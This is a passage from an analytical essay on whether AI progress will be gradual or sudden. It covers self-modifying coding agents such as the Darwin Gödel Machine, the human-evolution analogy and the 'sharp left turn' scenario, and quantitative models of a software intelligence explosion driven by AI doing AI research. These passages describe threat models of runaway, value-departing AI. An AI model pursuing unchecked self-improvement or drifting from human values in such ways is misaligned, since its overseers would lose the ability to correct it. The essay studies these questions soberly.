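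Novelty search also had more guidance than its name suggests. Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as different if they finished in different places, and the task was to finish in the right place. They acknowledge that this choice steers the search. Rewarding robots for spinning at unusual speeds would probably have done little to help them solve mazes. Somebody also had to check whether each robot had reached the goal, because the novelty score didn't record this.

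The maze with two missing walls is the best model of technological change. Robots could leave it and wander across an empty plain where every new place was novel but useless, and novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs. Inventors can likewise produce endless new devices that nobody wants. Cost and demand partly limit what they make, as walls would limit the robots, but buyers are then selecting inventions for usefulness, so the process is no longer a search for novelty alone. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search isn't a panacea.

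### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these ideas to AI systems. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Real AI systems can't produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming problems instead.

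Each agent in their system is a language model plus the code around it, which includes its instructions, tools and problem-solving procedure. The language model never changes. At each step, a second model reads the records of an agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent then adds to its own code. The new version takes the tests, and if it can still edit code, it joins an archive of all the working versions so far.

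The system chooses which agent to modify next by chance, with these weights:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves half the problems and already has four working offspring has a weight of 0.5/5, or 0.10. An agent that solves 30% but has no offspring has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker one. A higher score still raises an agent's chance of being tried, and that chance never falls to zero.

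After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software, up from 20.0%. On the full version of Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also tried weaker versions of the system, using 50 of the Polyglot problems:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 problems |
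|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated almost all the progress. This comparison seems the most favourable to stepping stones, but it shows that losing earlier designs hinders progress and provides little evidence about whether aiming at a high score is a mistake. The version without an archive built on the latest working agent even if it was worse than the one before, so it lost good designs as well as odd ones.

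The version that always modified the best agent is a fairer test of aiming. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so aiming narrowly worked, but less well than keeping other options open. The winning SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always chose the best agent would probably not have modified them.

The remaining third of the gain is less certain. On Polyglot it amounts to four problems out of 50. Three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 30% scored by the version that always chose the best agent looks lower by more than chance. But Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for that version, and another run might have done better.

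An improvement developed for one task can serve another, but this depends heavily on which task came first. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file, while SWE-bench tasks can involve changing several, which may be why the tools developed on SWE-bench, the harder setting, transferred better.

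### Successors from 2026

The original system used a fixed procedure for suggesting improvements, which its designers had written for programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure as well. The researchers also tried the system on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. In five runs, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71 on the paper task and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot task. Without an archive, the medians were 0 and 0.12.

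These gains look larger than they are because the starting agent gave its answers on the papers in the wrong format and scored zero. The version without an archive still had the weakness that each new agent replaced the last regardless of its score.

The researchers used improvement procedures that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks to develop agents for marking solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. These procedures produced much better markers than the original procedure, which had achieved a median improvement of zero in 50 steps. Nearly all the benefit came from the procedures rather than from the agents they had previously produced. The procedures were thus useful for a task that nobody had selected them for. However, the researchers say they have not shown that improvement speeds itself up.

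Other successors still aim at better programming but measure progress differently. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine judges whole branches of the family tree, so an agent with a poor score can get further attempts if its descendants do well. As with the finger trap, the route to the goal can then include steps that seem to lead away from it.

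Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, used a language model as a judge to compare the agents' code and predict which would work better. Their system reached 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 steps, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after 80. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different models to write the changes. Without the judge, however, Fu and colleagues' system reached 29.8%. In one run, the judge picked an agent with a lower test score than several others, and that agent's offspring became the best in the run.

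The same researchers found that test scores can be misleading on TerminalBench, a set of longer tasks. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 problems used during the search, and the highest-scoring new agent solved 19. But in repeated tests on all 89 problems, that new agent averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's top choice had solved 18 of the 50 problems but averaged 36.7% in the repeated tests.

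Luck could easily explain the 19. If 20 equally good agents each had a 28% chance of solving any given problem, the luckiest would typically solve about 20 of 50. The judge had also found that a major new feature in the highest-scoring agent was switched off by default. These results come from one search with the judge and one without, so they need repeating. They suggest that a search can fail because its measure is noisy, even if the goal is close and the measure points in the right direction on average.

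### When new variants stop being new

An archive of stepping stones is useful only if its contents differ. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested whether language models keep producing different programs when nothing selects among them. They gave a model a short program, asked it for a changed version, and repeated the request on each new version for 300 steps. They ran 150 of these chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs.

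Reducing each program to a skeleton separated structural changes from small substitutions. Changing a right turn to a left turn leaves the skeleton the same, while adding a loop changes it. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, and many chains ended up alternating between the same few programs. A conventional method, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with random code, produced about 143 different skeletons.

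The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the request. A request for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. The number also varied by model. One that reasoned before answering produced as many as 225, but the researchers ran each combination of model and wording only once. The programs were in a tiny language for controlling an agent on a grid, and the researchers compared the programs' structure rather than their behavior.

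Gurkan and colleagues therefore haven't shown that self-improving systems will stop producing new designs. Such systems also select among their variants and respond to recorded failures, and both could push a model away from the forms it produces most often. But the result weakens the hope that a language model will supply endless variety by itself. If it keeps producing familiar designs, storing all of them won't create many new paths.

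### What AI researchers borrowed

The history of AI provides a larger but untidy test. Several of the field's most important ingredients came from people who were working on something else.

Chip companies developed graphics processors for video games. Drawing a scene requires the same simple arithmetic for many points at once, and training a neural network also consists largely of simple arithmetic that a computer can do in parallel. The 2013 post *The Singularitarian's burden* lists the use of these chips for supercomputing as an under-publicised exaptation. A year earlier, researchers at the University of Toronto had won a leading image-recognition contest with a network trained on two gaming cards.

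This illustrates Dew and colleagues' cost argument for exaptation. Few people wanted to train large neural networks in 2000, so a company would have struggled to pay for a specialised chip. Gamers paid for the development instead. In 2007 the American chip company Nvidia released software that made general computing on its chips much easier, and it later added circuits designed for neural networks. Adaptation to the new use followed, as it had with the microwave oven.

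The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is a weaker case. As the introduction to *Darwin Gödel Machine* points out, it built on years of earlier work on recurrent neural networks and attention mechanisms. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Translation already involved producing text one piece at a time, so writing other kinds of text was a short step. The designers also said they planned to try the transformer on images, audio and video, so they foresaw wide use, though not its full extent.

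Engineers once used language models mostly to help speech-recognition and translation systems choose between possible sentences, by estimating which words were likely to come next. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large model trained to predict text taken mostly from the web, and people found that it could sometimes write simple programs. But on a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021, GPT-3 solved none, while a model with further training on public code solved about 29%. Developers learned from the unexpected ability what to pursue, but they had to train models for it before it became very useful.

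People choose these examples with hindsight, as they do the famous exaptations in other industries. Still, earlier attempts to build AI directly give the examples some support. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent about a decade developing special computers for AI based on formal logic. Meanwhile, ordinary computers, which companies had developed for other customers, improved so quickly that the special ones found almost no market.

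### What AI researchers aimed at

DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, both declared general AI as a goal early on, and they went on to produce many of the leading systems. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim, that aiming at a distant goal is self-defeating. If that were true, they should have done worse than laboratories with modest commercial aims.

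Much of the progress in language models was ordinary adaptation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a model's prediction errors fell smoothly as they increased its size, training data and training computation. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable values, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Developers were spending large sums to extend a known trend, much as aircraft designers had once worked on bigger engines.

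More recently, developers have used reinforcement learning to make their models better at programming. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Programming suits this method well because a computer can run the code and check the result. The method resembles Lenski's experiment with all nine functions rewarded and has little in common with novelty search. The problems range from easy to hard, and the model is rewarded for solving the easy ones too.

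Scaling also challenges the idea that people pursuing ambitious goals have no useful measure of progress. Language models that predicted text better also became better at translating, answering questions and programming. Nobody had originally chosen prediction error as a route to general AI, and developers couldn't tell from the error alone which abilities would appear or when. But once they noticed the connection, they could work towards general AI by reducing prediction error.

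DeepMind and OpenAI also spent much of their early effort on systems that played games such as Go and Dota 2, and those systems did not grow into general assistants. But some of the reinforcement learning methods developed on games and simulated robots later proved useful for training language models. So even people aiming at general AI produced some of their stepping stones without knowing what they would be used for.

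Reuse better explains where the main parts came from. Someone forecasting AI in 1995 by studying AI laboratories would have missed the importance of video games. Directed work better explains how fast progress has been since about 2020, because by then developers knew which parts they wanted and were spending heavily to improve and combine them. The change resembles Corning's move from accumulating knowledge about glass to deliberately making optical fibre. The argument about distant goals should predict roughly this change, if its supporters drop the word "fail" and say only that aiming becomes more useful as the goal gets closer.

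The contribution of laboratories that wanted general AI is hard to measure, because nobody can rerun the past fifteen years without them. Other companies had uses for better translation, search and programming tools, and might have scaled up the same methods somewhat later. The laboratories' early success may also have come from the chips, data and methods they inherited. A group with the same goal and money in 1985 would probably have achieved much less.

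*The Singularitarian's burden* predicted that, for at least another twelve years, developing reusable technology would be more productive than engineering the singularity. This prediction is difficult to score because the post gives no rule for classifying a project like GPT-3. OpenAI developed GPT-3 as part of an attempt to build general AI, but trained it on chips descended from gaming hardware and used a design first tested on translation. The model then became a component in thousands of other companies' products.

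## Whether the rise of human intelligence predicts a jump in AI

Another argument for a jump in AI compares humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, yet humans have flown to the Moon and chimpanzees have made little more than simple tools. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain had such a large effect, a small change to an AI system might too. Years of steady progress in AI would then be a poor guide to what came next.

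### From apes to the Moon

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and have a larger prefrontal cortex, but the overall anatomy has hardly changed. The two species have been separate for only a few hundred thousand generations, which is too short for selection to build a complicated new organ, because a mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common.

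Yudkowsky infers that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as it rose. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between the early ape-like *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been far longer. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", since nobody can measure how much intelligence improved in each interval.

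He supports it with a result from population genetics. Suppose a mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N. Then:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 × ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, brain evolution would have become very slow.

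However, the formula counts offspring, which are an imperfect measure of intelligence. Someone only slightly cleverer than the neighbours might attract many more mates. Yudkowsky accepts that this would inflate the reward for small gains in intelligence, and an AI system working on a scientific problem would not get that extra reward.

The brain's energy use, about 20% of the body's total, provides better evidence. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking was of little use, selection would have favoured a smaller brain. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy for most of that period.

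Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished strongly, rival species would have nearly caught up with humans. But some close relatives did nearly catch up. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago, and modern humans may have helped eliminate them.

Human achievement rose suddenly, mostly in the past 12,000 years, long after brains had reached their present size. This doesn't show that the intelligence of individuals jumped, and Yudkowsky himself describes the growth of brain size over time as a straight line or a gentle upward curve. Whether AI's achievements will rise as suddenly depends on why gradual changes in brains had such a sudden effect.

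### What selection was rewarding

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered an explanation for the rapid rise of human intelligence, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes at length. A chimpanzee's success in leaving offspring has little to do with designing technology, doing science or building up knowledge over generations. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at all of these, but selection would not have favoured those changes. As conditions changed for early humans, these abilities began to help them leave offspring, and could then improve quickly.

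Christiano adds that selection acts mainly on individuals. A group that accumulates knowledge may do extremely well, but the person who passes it on gains very little. AI developers, by contrast, choose systems for their usefulness all along. If a crude ability is worth something, somebody will develop it early, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly continuously.

The terms exaptation and adaptation fit Christiano's contrast well, though he doesn't describe it that way. Selection shaped ape brains for finding food, handling objects and dealing with other apes, and humans later used them for algebra. Yudkowsky similarly marvels that people play chess with visual systems that evolved to distinguish tigers. On Christiano's account, human science looks sudden because it is an exaptation, whereas the usefulness of AI will be an adaptation with a trend that people can follow. AI Impacts found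 the same pattern in technology, where jumps were much more common in individual features than in overall performance.

Human evolution and AI development each seem to involve both adaptation and exaptation. Once early humans depended on shared knowledge, selection probably favoured better learners, which would make some of our capacity for culture an adaptation. AI developers also sometimes get abilities they didn't select for, as OpenAI did when it found that GPT-3 could write simple programs. Christiano's reply therefore gives good reason to expect smooth progress in abilities that developers measure and reward, but much less reason to expect it in other abilities.

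Smooth growth can still be fast. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Ngo points out that this is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

The history of language models partly supports Christiano's view. Companies sold translation and programming tools based on them years before any model could do a programmer's whole job. A system well below human level can evidently be worth a lot of money, even though a chimpanzee can't do useful scientific work. But there could still be a threshold at a higher level of ability, such as the point where a system can run a long research project without help.

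### Did other animals miss out on culture by accident?

Christiano's explanation assumes that a little more culture would have been useful to other animals, or at least within easy reach, and that selection happened not to favour it. Ngo challenges this. He distinguishes cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching, from general mental skills such as memory and from social skills such as reading emotions. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but poor at the cultural ones. Parrots can pronounce words but don't have even a simple language of their own.

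He considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers aim at it |
| It would be useful, but selection did not favour it directly | 45% | Progress should be smoother, because developers do select for usefulness |
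| It is too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Developers could add it quickly once a system has the other skills |

Only the 45% explanation supports Christiano. The other two, which total 55%, would allow a jump even if developers had been working towards the ability for years.

The case for saying that a little culture is of little use rests partly on copying errors. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and passes it to one other person, the average number of people who have the skill before it dies out is:

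1 / (1 − p)

A skill copied with 90% accuracy lasts for 10 people on average. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. But raising accuracy from 50% to 55% only extends the chain from 2 people to about 2.2, so the same gain of five percentage points helps a species much more if it already copies well. Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland that supports this idea, and adds that culture may also become much more valuable in larger groups.

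This produces a steep rise, but not necessarily a jump. Copying accuracy could improve slowly, and some skills are easier to copy than others. People might have reliably learned from each other how to catch a fish long before they could do the same for building a house, so the total stock of skills could grow quite smoothly.

The case for an accident of selection rests on the cooperation that language requires. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener may be deceived, so selection on individuals might not favour the first steps towards language even if everyone would benefit from the later ones. Ngo objects that animals help one another in other ways, often beginning with relatives, and that language could have started within families too. He still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

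The complexity of culture is harder to assess. Human infants learn language remarkably well, and that ability may have required a lot of earlier mental evolution. If so, breeding chimpanzees for language would achieve little until they had improved in other ways.

### Could AI developers miss something simple?

Even if selection did pass over something simple, Christiano's reply works only if developers won't do the same. Ngo doubts that developers will always notice simple improvements. Many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for an ape.

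A missed idea may matter more in AI than in most industries because computing power keeps growing. If a new idea works better with more computation, a developer who discovers it ten years late can immediately apply it on a much larger scale. This could cause a delayed jump, like the one that came with the first non-stop transatlantic flight. But if more computation can substitute for a missing idea, steady growth in computing power would make progress smoother. Ngo guesses that AI has moved from the second situation towards the first.

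Developers may also want an ability without knowing how to reward it. They train on tasks that are easy to score and hope the resulting skills will be useful elsewhere, as happened with GPT-3. The model's usefulness for other tasks is then partly an exaptation, even if the developers intended it.

Ngo gives a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Christiano's argument doesn't require a condition this strict, because developers can overlook good ideas for years and still make steady progress if they keep finding others, and people can do whatever an incomplete system can't. Ngo concludes that the argument is plausible but far from fully convincing, and says that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

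### Learning that survives the learner

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the leap in human intelligence had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which AI systems suddenly become capable across many fields while their behaviour departs from human values. Pope's essay won the $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

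Animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned, so nearly all of that learning disappears when the parents die. Culture let humans keep part of what each generation had learned. Pope estimates the effect by supposing that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, compared with one round of genetic selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of the learning survives, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

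The number is very rough because nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a round of selection. The mechanism is still persuasive because it explains how achievements could increase rapidly while brains improved gradually. Better brains made little lasting difference as long as what individuals learned was lost when they died.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. They have usually trained each new model from scratch, but each also uses far more computation than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering everything that went into them would therefore be a modest gain, far smaller than the one culture brought.

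Yudkowsky had already considered whether culture was a gain a species can make only once. He replied that humans may have barely begun to share what they know. People can't copy a complete skill to one another, but AI systems might be able to. He also asked why printing seemed to bring such large gains if speech had already given humans this one-time gain.

The first small amount of sharing could still matter most. Suppose, adapting an example from Yudkowsky, that a group's progress is proportional to its size multiplied by the fraction of learning it keeps. A thousand people who keep 1% make more progress than a hundred million who keep nothing. But if the hundred million also start keeping 1%, they make a thousand times as much progress as a thousand people who keep everything. Perfect sharing therefore needn't overcome a large difference in numbers. This offers only limited reassurance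 about AI, because developers can run as many copies of a system as their chips allow.

Pope thinks AI capability could still rise rapidly if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human intelligence, and thinks forecasters should study them directly instead of reasoning from human evolution.

### Objections to Pope

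*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, questions whether culture was an easy gain. Many species pass on information outside their genes, so if this offered a huge, easy benefit, it would be surprising that almost none of them obtained it. The post suggests that coordination and symbolic communication also matter a great deal. It adds that human genes have been evolving alongside culture for around ten thousand generations, which makes the original cause hard to identify. For example, human children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but that ability may be a result of the leap rather than its cause.

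This is a serious problem for Pope, who needs to know what caused the human leap to say that AI lacks that cause. It is equally serious for anyone who uses the leap to predict a jump in AI.

Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because its mad managers fit landmines as hubcaps. He says the only lesson for other carmakers is not to use landmines. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if such a company dominated the market and built the best cars in the world, its rivals should take an interest. Mowshowitz has a point, because however wasteful evolution was, fairly small changes to an ape did lead to a species that does science. That is evidence about what is possible, though Pope's argument is mostly about how fast it would happen.

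The main recent contribution is *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025) by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes emphasises what he calls autonomous learning, including people's ability to tell whether ideas fit together and make sense. Somebody has to make a discovery and recognise that it is right before culture can preserve it. An AI system that could do this well would depend much less on what people had already written down. Like Pope, Byrnes argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for the development of general AI, but he does not share Pope's conclusion about the danger.

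Language models may also have a bottleneck more like the animals' than Pope allows. A model can learn a new method while working on a long task, but it loses what it learned when the task ends unless somebody saves the result. Developers recover some of this learning by training later models on records of successful work, and agents can leave written notes for other agents. It is unclear how much is still lost. The loss is probably far smaller than it was for the animals, but it could be larger than Pope's comparison of training runs suggests.

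### Was the human change abrupt?

Anthropologists have not settled why humans alone accumulated so much culture. Stout and Hecht (2017) find it puzzling that more species haven't adopted such a beneficial strategy. They also warn that evolutionary biologists' usual method, comparing species, is poorly suited to an event that happened only once. They trace human technology to the hand-eye coordination that primates share. This account is compatible with exaptation followed by refinement, but it doesn't establish whether selection failed to favor culture or whether culture needed other skills first.

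The archaeological evidence shows slow change at first. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Handaxes appeared roughly 1.75 million years ago, and people made the same basic kind for more than a million years. Archaeologists once described a sudden "revolution" in art and technology about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, based mainly on sites in Europe. They later found beads and prepared pigments more than 100,000 years old in Africa, which makes the change look more gradual, though researchers still disagree about its timing.

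Technological change can start slowly and then speed up without a threshold in the brain. The combinatorial equation that Koppl and colleagues applied to economic history produces this pattern when people just keep combining the things they have. Population growth would also speed up discovery, because more people would be looking.

The human example also gives no basis for predicting how long a jump in AI would take. The estimate depends on whether we compare fractions of total time or numbers of generations, and the analogy gives no reason to prefer either. The 10,000 years or so since farming became established are about one six-hundredth of the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The same fraction of the 70 years since AI research got its name is about six weeks. But 10,000 years is also about 400 human generations, and 400 generations of AI models,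 at one a year, would take four centuries.

### A test using old and new models

Researchers can't breed chimpanzees for culture for a few thousand years, but they could run a similar experiment on AI. They could give a model a series of difficult research tasks and have it write notes for a fresh copy of itself, which would use the notes and add to them. Other copies would attempt the same tasks without notes. Developers keep some old models, as Lenski's team keeps frozen bacteria, so the researchers could compare several generations of models.

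Researchers testing for a jump in AI ability would have to train every model to write and use notes before testing it. Otherwise a failure might only mean that nobody had selected for the skill, which is the explanation Christiano gives for chimpanzees. They should also score partial progress as well as complete success, because a pass-or-fail score can make a small improvement look like a jump. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task only 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

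If Christiano is right, weak models should gain something from notes once they have been trained to use them, and each better model should gain a little more. If a little culture is of little use, or too hard to acquire without other skills, weak models should gain almost nothing despite their training, and a slightly stronger model should suddenly gain a great deal. Small gains for every model would favour Pope's view that AI systems have little lost learning to recover. A sudden gain that also appeared in the partial scores would worry a forecaster most, because earlier models would have given no warning even though developers had been aiming for the ability.

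## What each model implies for an intelligence explosion

Adaptation, exaptation and recombination lead to different forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Adaptation gives the most definite forecast, because it treats AI research as steady improvement on a known measure, such as how much useful work a chip can do. Exaptation makes the date hard to predict. Recombination allows a long period of slow progress before a rapid rise.

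### A feedback loop with a threshold

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the adaptation forecast with an imaginary team of AI systems that can do every part of AI research on a fixed number of chips. The team starts with one system, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two systems.

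Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If the second doubling takes six papers, two systems need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes three papers, two systems finish it in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 50% more papers than the last, each is faster than the one before, and all the doublings together take eight months. Real software can't improve without limit, so the model must stop applying before then.

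The *returns to research*, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If I is cumulative research effort, efficiency is proportional to I^r. On fixed chips, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so with suitable units:

dI/dt = I^r

When r is exactly 1, research effort grows exponentially. When r is above 1 and I starts at 1, the solution is:

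I = (1 − (r − 1)t)^(−1/(r − 1))

This reaches infinity at t = 1/(r − 1). When r is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. For the imaginary team, r is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.71 in the accelerating case.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

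| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Growth in the software eventually runs away if r is above 1 and doesn't if r is below 1, but the two cases differ less at first. The first three doublings take 3.6 months if r is 0.8 and 2.7 months if r is 1.2, so an observer would struggle to tell from them whether growth will run away.

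The starting speed also matters. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that fully automated research might shorten this to a month or two. They reasoned that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model can also run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands at the time. But early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

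### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems do the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Software efficiency, A, grows at the rate θE^λA^(−β), where E is current research effort and θ sets the overall speed. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises with A only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

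Duplicated work doesn't change this threshold, but it makes any acceleration gentler. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, that ratio is 0.89 without duplication (λ = 1) and 0.94 when λ is 0.5.

These are the central estimates that Epoch AI and Eth and Davidson report:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
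| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Graphics processors, 2006 to 2022 | About 5 |

Chess has the best data, because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and measured the developers' effort by the number of tests they ran. The resulting estimate had a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so even with the best data, we can't tell whether chess is above or below the threshold.

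For the other four software fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate for efficiency and a count of people publishing papers. One data point per field is too few to check how well the equation fits. The 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The computer vision estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, while the feedback loop depends on the cost of running one.

Eth and Davidson think that r for AI software as a whole is higher than such figures suggest. They think it might double because developers can combine better training methods with improvements to the finished model, such as better tools and instructions, and might double again because of new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips stays fixed. These adjustments rest on judgement, and they are larger than the distance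 between most of the estimates and the threshold. A commenter on a related forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence, since half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories.

### Whether fixed chips would stop the loop

AI software improved while developers were buying far more chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. If those experiments caused much of the progress, additional AI researchers would achieve less without more chips.

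Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to allow for this, using figures mostly from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They estimated that computing made up about two-thirds of research input, based on its share of research spending. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of combined input gives:

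r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If the supply of chips stayed fixed during an intelligence explosion, only labour, which accounts for a third of the input, would grow. The relevant figure would then be a third of r, or about 0.32. The same correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including those based on published papers that were originally above 1.

Eth and Davidson have a reply, which is that better software also makes experiments cheaper. If a laptop can train a model that once needed a data centre, researchers can run more experiments without buying anything. The two positions fit into one formula:

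effective r = r × (1/3 + 2/3 × φ)

Here φ is 0 if experiments need as much computing power as ever, and 1 if the computing power they need falls as fast as software gets more efficient. If r is 1.4, the loop runs away when φ is above about 0.57. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which is some evidence that they can. But OpenAI was predicting how a known method would behave at a larger scale, and it may be harder to find out whether a new method will work at that scale.

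The formula also assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, research goes only as fast as the experiments do, and a high r doesn't help. Ho and Whitfill add that the usual equation sets no limit on how much research can be done at once. With enough researchers, it allows unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

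They propose testing these assumptions directly. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much the researchers improve the software. It could also check how often methods that work in small models still work in large ones. They concede that only a few organisations could afford the largest tests.

Training time could also slow an intelligence explosion, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson point out that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on speed. A 30-fold gain would let them train a model effectively ten times as large in a third of the time. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes a third as long as the last, all the runs together take three months. Retraining would therefore delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided that every generation brought a gain large enough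 to split between model size and speed.

### A smooth trend with a sudden effect

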